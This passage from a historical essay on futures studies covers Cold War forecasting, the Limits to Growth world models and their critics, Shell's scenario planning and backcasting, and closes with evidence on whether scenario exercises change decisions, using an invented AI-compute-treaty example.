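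The figure looks like a guess, and it counts a ministry's planning for schools together with an air force's planning for bombers. But the complaint about money was reasonable, because whoever pays for a forecast usually chooses the question. An air force is more likely to pay for an estimate of how many missiles the enemy will have than for a study of how both sides could do without missiles.

Jungk's remedy was the future workshop, a meeting of people affected by a decision, such as the residents of a neighbourhood or the staff of a hospital. They discussed their fears and complaints, imagined what they would like instead and looked for ways to achieve it. A workshop could bring out wishes that no expert had thought to ask about. It was a much poorer way to find out whether a plan would work, and the city council could ignore the residents.

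Some of the criticism of RAND was unfair. Andersson writes that Delphi, which estimated the probability of nuclear war without questioning its desirability, became a symbol of what the critics disliked. But the 1964 study asked its war panel how governments could make war less likely, and its automation panel rated policies for desirability. Helmer also attacked the "new fatalism" of people who accepted whatever technology brought them. He and Jungk both wanted society to choose its future, and differed mainly over who should choose.

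Kahn could reply that governments were already preparing for nuclear war and that refusing to describe one would not stop them. Opponents of the arms race also used his kind of scenario. In West Germany, a group under the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker divided the country into zones and used a computer to estimate the deaths and damage that various nuclear attacks would cause. West Germany could not defend itself in any of the group's scenarios. The study supported Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of easing tension with the East, although its design made it likely to confirm what von Weizsäcker already believed.

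### Prognostics and a world federation

Communist governments had their own version of the field, prognostics, which grew out of Soviet planning between the wars. The work was dangerous under Stalin, and the Romanian regime imprisoned the philosopher Pavel Apostol. After Stalin's death in 1953, Soviet leaders came to see computers and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, as tools for managing society. Seefried notes that the academies of science in the socialist states set up sections for prognostics. Members could study how to reach communism and how quickly, but the idea of an open choice between futures contradicted party doctrine.

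A group in Czechoslovakia under Radovan Richta went furthest in testing that limit. In *Civilization at the Crossroads* (1966), it argued that science and automation were changing industrial society so deeply that Marxism would have to make room for individual creativity. After Soviet-led troops invaded in August 1968, the authorities reduced Czechoslovak prognostics to economic forecasting.

Mankind 2000 had hoped to bring such people together with Western futurists. The World Futures Studies Federation eventually did so. It grew out of a 1972 congress in Bucharest, which Nicolae Ceaușescu's government sponsored and kept under surveillance. When the delegates discussed "futures" in the plural, a party representative objected that the letter "s" breached doctrine. The Soviet forecaster Igor Bestuzhev-Lada was apparently threatened with prison when he went home.

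The federation adopted its statutes in Paris in 1973, at the headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. It promised to promote critical thinking about the future "among all people", but it never came close to representing them. Its organisers turned down an invitation to meet in Tanzania because they doubted an African country could manage the arrangements. In 1980, by Andersson's figures, it had 152 European members, 71 North Americans, 30 Africans and 30 Asians. Europe and North America supplied nearly four fifths of these members, the same share that Mankind 2000 had complained about in the funding of forecasts.

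### West Germany tries to steer

Many West Germans had associated planning with communist East Germany, but this changed in the mid-1960s. The economy had grown for years, economists seemed to know how to manage it, and politicians of several parties wanted government to become more "rational". The Chancellery set up a planning staff in 1967. Brandt's government, which took office in 1969, enlarged it into a department meant to plan all fields of policy 5 to 15 years ahead.

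The Berlin Centre for Futures Research was founded in 1968. Its chief executive, Heinz Hermann Koelle, was an aerospace engineer who had worked for NASA. One of its projects was a computer model of Berlin that would work as an early warning system. Koelle's team divided the city's condition into sectors and looked for indicators of each. Politicians were to supply targets, dates and thresholds. If an indicator was about to cross its threshold, the system would raise an alarm, and the model would simulate the effects of possible decisions.

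The team even expected to turn the mayor's policy statement into variables. Researchers can express a promise of new housing as a number of flats, but they cannot quantify a promise of a better city until somebody decides what "better" means. Politicians often choose such words because their supporters disagree about what would be better.

The centre also received two million marks to improve planning in the federal administration. Four of its researchers were to spend three months as assistants in four ministries, recording what officials knew and how they prepared decisions. An information system would then help align the officials' work with their ministers' aims. Chancellery officials objected that the researchers had no experience of administration, and some feared that civil servants would lose their discretion. Adolf Theis, the official who had first praised the centre, complained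 that he could not understand its texts. His group turned instead to a study by the consultants McKinsey. The Berlin model lost its funding in stages in 1972 and 1974, while still in its pilot phase.

By then the planning department was failing too. Other ministries feared losing influence, and the finance minister, Helmut Schmidt, stopped the Chancellery from coordinating its plans directly with the budget. In the summer of 1971 it became clear that the government could not afford all the promised reforms. The oil crisis of 1973 and the recession that followed made the shortage of money much worse. Ministers were now fighting over which programmes to cut, and the department had little to offer them because it had been designed to coordinate new ones.

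Both of the centre's projects ended too early to show whether its models could forecast anything. They failed because the researchers treated political disagreement as a shortage of information. The centre seems to have learned from this. In 1975 its new deputy chairman, the sociologist Rainer Mackensen, described its task more modestly as studying possible developments, judging them against different aims and finding out how far public decisions could influence them. Seefried sees a similar "pragmatic turn" across much of the field in the 1970s, as futurists paid more attention to the limits of forecasting and to the people affected.

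### Who may speak for the future

Andersson reads this whole history as a struggle over who had the authority to speak for the future. She contrasts people who treated the long term as something to manage and wanted to control the Cold War world with people who saw the future as a moral question, open to imagination, and wanted to transform that world. Her archival work on the Ford Foundation supports this reading, as does the quarrel in Bucharest over a single letter.

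Seefried also describes bitter rivalries over money, prestige and ideas, and remarks that some of Andersson's claims echo the 2015 German edition of Seefried's own book. But she distinguishes three styles of thought, while Andersson draws one main dividing line, and she puts more weight on what the rivals took from each other. Several of the people involved are hard to place on either side of Andersson's line. De Jouvenel took Ford money and spoke at RAND, and his association later housed the world federation's headquarters. The Berlin centre's founding brochure included an article by Jungk urging readers to shape the future rather than merely witness history.

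Andersson's account explains more about who could afford to produce forecasts and who was invited to discuss them, while Seefried's explains more about how methods passed between opponents and why some confident planners changed their minds. In Bonn, the fight was between the Chancellery and the other ministries, and neither the military forecasters nor the peace movement decided the outcome. The forecasters in Berlin lost the confidence of the officials who had hired them, rather than becoming the new ruling class Jungk had feared.

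## World models and The Limits to Growth, 1970 to today

After the Berlin researchers tried to model a city, Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to model the world. In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group that the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei had brought together to discuss humanity's long-term problems. According to Hayes (2012), he sketched a model of the world's economy and ecosystem on the flight home and had a working prototype a few weeks later. A team at MIT under Dennis Meadows then built a fuller version, World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) described the results for general readers and has sold 10 million copies.

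### Stocks, flows and delays

Forrester's method, system dynamics, describes a system as a set of stocks, such as people or money, and the flows that raise or lower them. When a flow depends on the size of its own stock, the two form a feedback loop. A positive loop speeds change up. For example, $100 in a bank at 7 per cent earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, because the first year's interest also earns interest. A negative loop slows change down. If 5 per cent of a population of 10,000 die each year and nobody is born, 500 people die in the first year but only 475 in the second.

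Delays make such systems hard to control. The pesticide DDT takes years to pass from fields to the sea and into fish. Meadows and colleagues calculated that if the world began to cut its use of DDT in 1970 and stopped by 2000, the amount in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and not return to its 1970 level until 1995. If governments waited for clear harm before acting, the harm would therefore continue for two more decades.

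World3 linked population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. In the model, factories produce machinery, some of which goes to farms, and more food per person lowers the death rate. Industry also uses up resources and gives off pollution, which shortens lives and damages harvests. As the best ores run out, mining takes a larger share of capital. Rising incomes lead people to want fewer children, but only after a generation or two. The computer calculated the flows, updated the stocks and repeated the process step by step from 1900 to 2100.

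The team had good data for some of the hundred or so links and almost none for others. For example, nobody knew how global pollution affected life expectancy. The modellers guessed that ten times the 1970 level would have almost no effect and a hundred times would have a large one, then checked that other guesses produced the same general pattern. They also simplified the world drastically. World3 had one resource to represent all minerals and fuels, one pollutant based on long-lived poisons such as lead and mercury, and one population with no countries or governments.

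### The runs

| Run | Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No major change in values or policies | Shortage of resources |
| Doubled resources | Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Recycling and pollution control | Also, resource use and pollution per unit of output fall to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| All technologies | Also, farm yields double and parents have only the children they want | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |
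| Stabilised | Births equal deaths from 1975, capital stops growing in 1990, and society uses less and pollutes less | Deliberate policy, with no collapse by 2100 |

In the standard run, industry grows until it needs an enormous supply of resources. Mining then absorbs so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Industry shrinks, and farms and hospitals lose the fertiliser, fuel and equipment they depend on. Population keeps rising for a while, because the many young people already born have children, and then falls as the death rate climbs.

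Doubling the resources lets industry grow for longer, until pollution overwhelms nature's capacity to absorb it. In the stabilised run, average income settles at about three times the world average of the time, or half the American average. In a looser version of this run, with two-child families instead of a fixed population, waiting from 1975 until 2000 to change course uses as many resources in those 25 years as starting in 1975 would use in 125.

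Meadows and colleagues wrote that none of these runs was a prediction and that the exact dates were not meaningful. But they also wrote that, without major changes in the present system, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This is a conditional forecast with a deadline, although what counts as a major change is very debatable.

### How long chromium would last

The book's best-known calculation did not need World3. Suppose that a reserve would last s years at the present rate of use, but that use grows at a rate r. After T years, people will have used (e^(rT) − 1)/r times the present yearly amount. The reserve runs out when this equals s, which gives:

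T = ln(rs + 1) / r

In 1970 the known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at constant use. With use growing 2.6 per cent a year, they would have lasted ln(0.026 × 420 + 1) / 0.026, or about 95 years. Five times as much chromium would have lasted only 154 years. This is the strongest point in *The Limits to Growth*, because it shows how little a big discovery helps if use keeps growing exponentially.

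The formula leaves out everything that might stop use from growing. As a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to another, and recycling becomes profitable. Meadows and colleagues knew this and built a separate model of chromium that included costs, better mining technology and substitution. In that model, use rose and then fell, and the metal remained affordable for 125 years, or 145 if the reserves doubled.

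The formula also treats reserves as fixed, whereas mining companies count as reserves only what they have found and can extract at a profit. For gold, the formula gave 9 years, or 29 with five times the reserves. Miners have since extracted several times the 353 million ounces then known, and gold mining continues.

### Prices, substitution and technical progress

The science policy group at the University of Sussex replied to the book with *Models of Doom* (1973), which Hayes considers the most carefully argued rebuttal. The Sussex researchers objected that the MIT team had built its pessimism into the assumptions. If people kept finding resources, recycling more and polluting less fast enough to match economic growth, the same kind of model would show collapse being postponed indefinitely.

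The MIT team had tested single improvements in technology, which it could defend as generous, while the Sussex group had in mind improvements that continue. If industry grows at 3.5 per cent a year, it doubles every 20 years, so after 40 years growth cancels a single cut in pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its earlier level. Growth would never overtake a cut of 3.5 per cent every year. Meadows and colleagues had reason to doubt that such progress could last, since each further cut tends to cost more. At one sugar factory, removing all the organic waste from the water would have cost a hundred times as much as removing 30 per cent.

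The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's prototype in 1973 and returned to the subject when the MIT team published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, complained that the modellers had invented their equations without estimating them from data, and that they allowed neither continuing technical progress nor the replacement of scarce inputs by plentiful ones. He then showed how much this mattered with a much simpler model. In it, income per person grows as long as:

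h > 0.2n + 0.1μ

Here h is the yearly rate of technical progress, n is population growth and μ is the share of the remaining resources that people use up each year. The 0.2 is the combined share of land and resources in the value of output, and the 0.1 is the share of resources alone. With population growing at 1 per cent and resources shrinking at 0.5 per cent, technology has to improve by only 0.25 per cent a year. In rich countries it had improved by 1 to 2 per cent. Even with the 2.1 per cent population growth of 1970, the threshold would be below 0.5 per cent.

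This result also depends on an assumption in Nordhaus's equation that labour and capital can replace any resource, however scarce. He acknowledged that if an essential input has no substitute and technology cannot reduce the need for it, the economy will decline even with perfect markets. So he thought the dispute was empirical and no model could settle it. For metals and fuels, the evidence of the past fifty years has mostly favoured him and the Sussex group.

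Pollution is a harder case for the critics, because nobody has to pay for using the atmosphere unless a government makes them. Nordhaus himself gave an example in which doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which means adding 600 billion tonnes of carbon, would be catastrophic. If two-thirds of emissions stay in the air, for 120 years on average, the world can emit at most (600/120) ÷ (2/3) = 7.5 billion tonnes a year indefinitely. That was a quarter more than it emitted in 1992, so without cleaner technology the world economy could have grown by only another quarter. Nordhaus stressed that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic. Technology has since become cleaner, but output has grown faster, and fossil fuels now release about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

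Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied to the first attack in *The debate on World dynamics*. They objected that Nordhaus had compared a single relationship from the model, between income and population growth, with data that also reflected food, crowding and pollution. This objection was fair, but the reply did not supply the missing estimates. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND critique, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was for making policy.

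### The Bariloche model

Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina raised a different objection in *Catastrophe or New Society?*. They pointed out that nearly two-thirds of humanity already lived in poverty, so most people were already living through the catastrophe that worried rich countries. They argued that the obstacles to a decent life were political, above all the unequal distribution of power, and that the MIT team had accepted the values of existing society without question.

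Their own model was openly normative. They started from the world they wanted, in which everyone had enough food, housing, education and health care, and asked whether each region could achieve it more or less with its own resources. For each year, the computer divided capital and labour among five sectors of the economy to maximise life expectancy, rather than output as an economist usually would.

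In the model, if countries adopted the proposed policies in 1980, Latin America would meet everyone's basic needs by 1992 and Africa by 2008. Asia at first failed to meet them because it ran out of farmland. After the modellers raised the maximum yield from four tonnes a hectare to six, Asia succeeded by 2020. Foreign aid of 2 per cent of rich countries' output hardly changed when regions met these needs, except for housing.

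The most useful result concerned distribution. In the richer part of South America, the poorest fifth of the people received 4 per cent of all income, so their average income was a fifth of the general average. If that distribution doesn't change, average income has to reach five times the cost of basic needs before the poorest fifth can afford them. For Latin America, this delayed the date when they could do so from 1992 to 2043. The calculation is simple enough to check by hand. World3 could not have produced it because it represented the population by a single average person.

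However, the model was a weak answer to *The Limits to Growth* on physical limits. Herrera and colleagues argued from geological and economic studies that minerals, energy and pollution control would stay affordable until 2060, and built this into the model as an assumption. Their results also relied on technical progress. When they assumed that this progress slowed after 1980 and stopped in 2000, the model's economies of Africa and Asia collapsed. Like the MIT team, they described a desirable world without explaining how governments would come to choose it.

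### Comparing the runs with events

In 2008 Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of the MIT runs with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. His comparison covered population, births and deaths, food, services, industrial output, resources and pollution, with carbon dioxide used to represent pollution.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with newer data and four runs, adding measures of human welfare and ecological footprint. This time the doubled-resources run and a run with rapid technical progress fitted best, and the stabilised run fitted worst. Growth stops within a decade or so in both of the best-fitting runs, but only the doubled-resources run ends in collapse. Herrington also reported that the differences between the runs were rarely big and sometimes insignificant.

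Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the parameters of a 2005 version of World3 to fit the data as closely as possible. The adjusted model still projects a collapse starting in the coming decade, but most variables peak higher and a few years later than before. According to the commentary *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, the recalibration varied 35 parameters to fit eight data series. With so many adjustable parameters and such smooth series, a close fit was likely whether or not the model was right about the future.

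These comparisons settle little for a more basic reason, which is that different assumptions about limits can produce similar growth for decades. Under both estimates for chromium, whether the reserve lasts 95 years or 154, use grows by 2.6 per cent a year for the first 95, so fifty years of perfect data on use would not show which estimate was correct. The runs of World3 similarly stay close together while everything is growing and separate near the turning point, at a date that depends on how many resources remain and how much pollution the planet can absorb. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note that researchers cannot easily check these quantities against data. Turner's best-fitting run ended in a resource crisis and one of Herrington's in a pollution crisis, which suggests that the data do not yet distinguish between the two.

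Taken literally, the early dates have already proved wrong. In EncycloReader's summary of the team's technical report, food and industrial output per person peak in 2015 and population peaks at seven billion in 2030. Both kinds of output have risen further since 2015, and population passed eight billion in 2022. In the main run of *Beyond the Limits*, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 per cent over thirty years, but actual food per person has grown. The MIT team had disclaimed exact dates, so these misses do not refute the idea of overshoot, but they are a reason to distrust new dates from the same model. Even a downturn in the 2030s would confirm only part of the model, because Meadows and colleagues held that it was valid only up to the point where growth ends.

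### From world models to climate models

Whatever its value as a forecast, The Limits to Growth gave governments and the public a way to discuss a problem that belonged to no single ministry or country and would take a century to unfold. Earlier warnings about population or pollution had usually treated one danger at a time. The assumptions in the book's model, World3, were written down, so critics could change one and run the model again. The Bariloche team went further and built its own model in response.

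The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which Eastern and Western countries founded near Vienna in 1972, gave the modellers a place to meet. The Bariloche team presented its work at the institute's second symposium on global modelling, in October 1974. *Latin American World Model* (Bruckmann, 1976) includes a statement by the institute's director, Howard Raiffa, who admitted that his own scientists' opinions of such models ranged "from ecstatic support to negative skepticism". He wanted to hear from rich and poor, socialist and non-socialist countries, and to make the models' documentation and software available to anyone interested. By 1982 the modellers were examining their own record. Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann sent the teams a questionnaire about their work and published the answers in *Groping in the dark* (1982).

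Several people at the 1974 meeting later shaped research on climate policy. The Japanese engineer Yoichi Kaya presented a model of world industry, and climate researchers still use his formula for splitting emissions into population, income, energy use and carbon content. Nordhaus wrote up one of the discussions of the Bariloche model. In 1975, while working at IIASA, he wrote *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, an early attempt to calculate the cheapest way of limiting the gas. He later built some of the first integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate in one set of equations.

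The Earth scientist Johan Rockström gives Dennis Meadows too much credit when he calls him the father of modern Earth system modelling, in remarks quoted by the blogger eoinaldo in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*. Models of the atmosphere grew mainly out of weather forecasting. The MIT team had more influence on the economic side of climate modelling, although much of that influence came through Nordhaus, who had set out to prove the team wrong.

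## Scenario planning and backcasting, 1967 to the present

When Pierre Wack joined the planning group of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in London in 1971, one of his first tasks was to read *The Limits to Growth* before it went on sale. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) says he settled on a looser method than that of the book's MIT team. He took much of it from Herman Kahn, whose Hudson Institute was by then selling scenarios to large companies. Scenario planning spread quickly, promoted mainly by Shell's apparent success with it in 1973. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) recounts that by 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using it.

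### Shell before the oil shock

From 1965 Shell planned with a forecasting system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. In 1967 its planners began studying the year 2000 using Kahn's approach, and they came to doubt that the company could keep expanding. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, tried out scenarios on a small scale. He built four from whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would open its oil market or keep protecting its national companies. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that they hardly helped anyone make decisions, because managers already knew that both matters were uncertain and each scenario suggested a different, obvious strategy.

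The London group's first set of global scenarios, in 1971, met the same response. Wack then looked for what he called predetermined elements, the future effects of events that have already happened, in questions that still seemed open. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the river will flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later.

Wack thought the position of the exporting countries already determined where oil prices were heading. American demand for imports was about to rise steeply, and most of the extra oil would have to come from the Persian Gulf. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves, but pumping at full speed would earn it more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. Indonesia could have used the money but had too little oil. Wack concluded that the exporters would hold back production and that prices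 would rise.

In September 1972 the group presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, supply was disrupted in 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate a price agreement with the oil companies. The B family showed what would have to be true for the steady growth that Shell's managers expected. One B scenario needed three "miracles": huge discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters willing to deplete their reserves for other people's benefit, and no emergency that required spare capacity. Wack thought the A family much more likely and used the B family to show managers how implausible their outlook was. These famous scenarios were therefore closer to a forecast with supporting arguments than to an even-handed range of possibilities.

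### What Shell foresaw and what it did not

In October 1973 Arab exporters cut production and imposed an embargo, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's planners had been right about the direction of prices and the reason for it, but they were about two years out on the timing and underestimated the size of the shock. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) reports that the highest price in the scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15 a barrel. A year later the exporters' official price was $11.65. The $6.15 figure was still much closer than the highest price in a Shell study of January 1971, which was $2.75 by 1975.

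Wack acknowledged that the group had not known when the disruption would come or how high prices would go, and that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios. Turnbull notes that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages. The scenarios also led to at least one expensive mistake. Shell expected higher oil prices to favour nuclear power, so it bought half of an American reactor business in 1973. It sold its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit.

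Wack and Jefferson disagree about when Shell's best-known scenario image first appeared. Wack compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and he dated these "Rapids" scenarios to 1973, before the oil embargo. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, says the term first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974. If he is right, the image came after the embargo it supposedly anticipated, although a Shell report of May 1973 had already described an oil crisis in plainer language.

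Later accounts claimed much more. The management magazine strategy+business credits Wack's team and its successors with alerting Shell's directors to the crisis of 1973, the second price shock of 1979, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Jefferson's account of 1979 differs. He began to suspect in March 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, but only one colleague on the scenario team supported him, and a scenario book of June 1978 went no further than mentioning a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. Although Jefferson has his own reputation to defend, the passing mention he describes falls well short of a warning. Some of the team's longer-term forecasts have held up better. In January 1977 it picked solar cells as the most likely challenger to coal and nuclear power, but expected them to have no major impact before the first decades of the twenty-first century.

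Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the legend to the late 1980s, when a business journalist, Art Kleiner, and his publisher presented Wack as a visionary who had learned to "see" from an Indian guru. Fosbrook doubts that scenarios made Shell more successful. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show the scenarios influenced the company and also reached the British government. Both may be right, since the scenarios could have changed what Shell did without making it more successful.

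Andersson (2020), in *Ghost in a Shell*, thinks that much of the purpose of Shell's scenarios was to influence outsiders. She finds that they repeatedly contrasted a prosperous world of open markets, led by multinational companies, with a declining world of meddling governments. A reader offered only those two would naturally choose the one that suited Shell. However, Jefferson recalls that most of the team found the gloomier world more realistic, so the planners were not simply writing propaganda.

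### The standard procedure

The method consultants usually teach today resembles Wack's disappointing French trial more than his 1972 work. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, popularised the method in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). The steps below use an invented example in which a government is deciding whether to join an international agreement that caps the computing power developers may use to train an AI system.

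1. Focal question. The team states the decision and the period it must cover: should the country sign in 2027, and on what terms, if the agreement has to work until 2040?
2. Driving forces. The team lists whatever could change the answer, such as the price of chips, more efficient training methods, military rivalry, public fear of AI and the number of companies able to build the strongest systems.
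3. Predetermined elements. It sets aside forces whose course is largely settled. An advanced chip factory takes years to build, so most of the chips of 2029 will come from factories that already exist or are under construction.
4. Critical uncertainties. It ranks the remaining forces by importance and unpredictability and keeps the top two. Here they are whether inspectors can detect a secret training run, and whether the major powers would rather cooperate or race.
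5. Two axes. It crosses the two uncertainties to get four worlds.
6. Four stories. It writes an account of how each world came about, gives it a memorable name and tries out the possible decisions in it.
7. Early indicators. It chooses signs that would show which world is approaching.

| | Major powers want to cooperate | Major powers want to race |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can detect secret training | "Open books": the cap holds, and members argue about its level | "Caught cheating": inspectors find violations, and nobody punishes them |
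| Inspectors cannot detect it | "Good faith": members comply, but every surprising new system raises suspicion | "Paper treaty": everyone signs and few comply |

A cap that members can never revise works well only in "Open books". An agreement with annual reviews and a right to withdraw also works in "Good faith", and it limits the damage to an honest member in the other two worlds. If a company matched the best existing system with a tenth of the computing power, that would be an early sign of a move towards the bottom row, because smaller training runs are easier to hide. The government might then press for rules on how people use AI systems as well as on how companies train them.

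### Working back from a chosen future

An exploratory scenario of this kind describes what could happen from the present onward. In backcasting, planners choose a future they want and work out what would have to happen first. The American physicist Amory Lovins argued for this approach in a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought that forecasts of growing energy demand were partly self-fulfilling, because governments used them to justify power stations and then encouraged people to use the electricity. He preferred to begin with the heat, light and transport that people would need in fifty years and work back to the cheapest and safest way of supplying them. His "soft path" relied on efficiency and renewable energy, in contrast to a "hard path" of large coal and nuclear plants.

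John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method backcasting in 1982 and later set out its steps. Planners turn their goals into measurable targets for an end date, describe the present system, and list the outside conditions that policy cannot change. They then construct a path from the present to the end date and examine its economic, social and environmental effects. If the effects are unacceptable, they revise the path or the goals. Robinson wanted to find out whether a desirable future was feasible and what it would involve, not how likely it was.

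American energy use in 2000 was far closer to Lovins's soft path than to his hard one, but renewable energy supplied much less of it than he had hoped. Jefferson recalls that two colleagues at Shell liked the soft path, but he expected the transition to be harder and longer than Lovins did.

A net-zero target shows how the reasoning works. Suppose that a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and wants net emissions of zero by 2050. Its planners expect forests and machines to remove 10 million tonnes a year by then, so its remaining emissions can be no higher than that. They decide to reserve this allowance for farming and aviation, which leaves nothing for cars. For any kind of equipment that has to be gone by the target date:

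latest decision = target date − lifetime of the equipment − notice that industry needs

If cars last 15 years, petrol car sales have to end by 2035 for none to be on the road in 2050. If manufacturers also need 5 years' notice, the government has to announce the end of sales by 2030, so it must decide almost immediately even though the target is decades away. An exploratory exercise on the same target could test, for example, whether the plan would still work if electricity became very expensive or a government opposed it.

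The International Energy Agency, which advises mainly rich countries, used backcasting in its 2021 roadmap to net zero by 2050. One milestone was a halt to sales of new fossil-fuel boilers from 2025, except those that could run on clean gases. Companies still sell them, so meeting the 2050 target will now require scrapping boilers early or removing more carbon. Backcasting is good at showing what a missed milestone will require later, but poor at judging whether governments will do it. A complete timetable can also make a very unlikely future seem achievable.

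### Do scenario exercises change minds?

Much of the evidence for scenario planning consists of success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives the example of the delivery company UPS, whose managers considered a scenario of a deregulated global market before it bought the retail chain Mail Boxes Etc. in 2001. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint". The criticism is fair, because companies rarely publicise the scenarios that misled them. Phadnis and colleagues mention a survey that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but strong companies may simply have more time and money to spend on scenario planning.

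Two early experiments on how scenarios affect people's confidence in their forecasts had conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, meaning they had become less confident. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast matters such as world population decades ahead, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker's study had no control group, and his students knew more about their subject, so either difference might explain the conflict.

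Phadnis and colleagues tested experts on real investment decisions in three workshops at American transport agencies that were planning for the next 30 years. The experts first gave their opinions of the proposed roads, railways and ports. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, and each scenario's group judged the investments as if that future were coming. Finally, the groups compared results.

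The experts changed 55 per cent of their judgements in the first workshop and 69 per cent in the second, but their confidence did not shift overall. In the second workshop, at a seaport, average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. After working with a single scenario, the seaport experts tended to favour investments that suited it. When they changed their minds about investments that their group had found useful, 63 per cent of the changes were favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. This result is partly circular, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful.

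The third workshop is the most relevant to long-lived rules. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose either to commit money to specific projects or to use one of three more flexible arrangements. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent after the experts had seen several scenarios. This is a substantial change for one day's work, but there was no control group. The experts had also just spent the afternoon discussing which investments were useful in every scenario, so they could easily have guessed what they were meant to learn. The statistical test treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

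Laboratory studies give scenarios some further support. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a loss instead of a gain. By their own assessment, the students also made better decisions than with traditional planning tools. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Imagining several futures helped players switch by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, but the benefit depended on their earlier performance.

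Real organisations may be harder to influence than players in a game. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and attributes the failure to strategic inertia, in which managers defend a failing strategy, put off a decision or leave it to somebody else. If this is typical, scenario planning is least effective where managers most need to change strategy. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found that participants in four companies moved towards more intuitive decisions, which is an improvement only if their intuitions are good.

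### Hidden possibilities, vivid stories and missing probabilities

Two axes leave out most of what could happen. If the team in the AI example had found six important uncertainties, each with two outcomes, its four stories would describe four of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If dozens of companies in many countries learned to build dangerous systems, a deal among the major powers would fail for a reason that none of the four stories includes.

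People are bad at noticing such gaps. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a test in which researchers showed hospitality managers a diagram of a problem's possible causes, with six of the twelve causes on one branch removed. The managers should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other", but they moved very little of it.

Practitioners answer that nobody can plan with 64 scenarios, and Wack came to think that even his six had been "far too many". This justifies a small set, but a team could choose the four combinations that would most damage its plan instead of the four produced by a single two-by-two matrix. Morphological analysis, which lists all the combinations and removes the contradictory ones, is more thorough but takes more work.

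Like Kahn's long chains of events, detailed scenarios can seem more probable than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. But the typical estimate was about 0.5 per cent for the second and 0.14 per cent for the first.

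Scenario writers depend on this kind of causal detail, so they should expect readers to overestimate how likely their stories are. Practitioners reply that managers are usually too sure that the present will continue. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* points to defence leaders in the 1920s who dismissed the aeroplane. A vivid story about a different future may offset that overconfidence, even if readers overrate the story, and a set of rival stories should keep them from settling on one. However, experts in the transport experiment who had worked with a single scenario drifted towards it, which gives some reason for caution. Anyone who publishes only one detailed scenario, whether of climate collapse or of runaway AI, loses the protection that a set provides.

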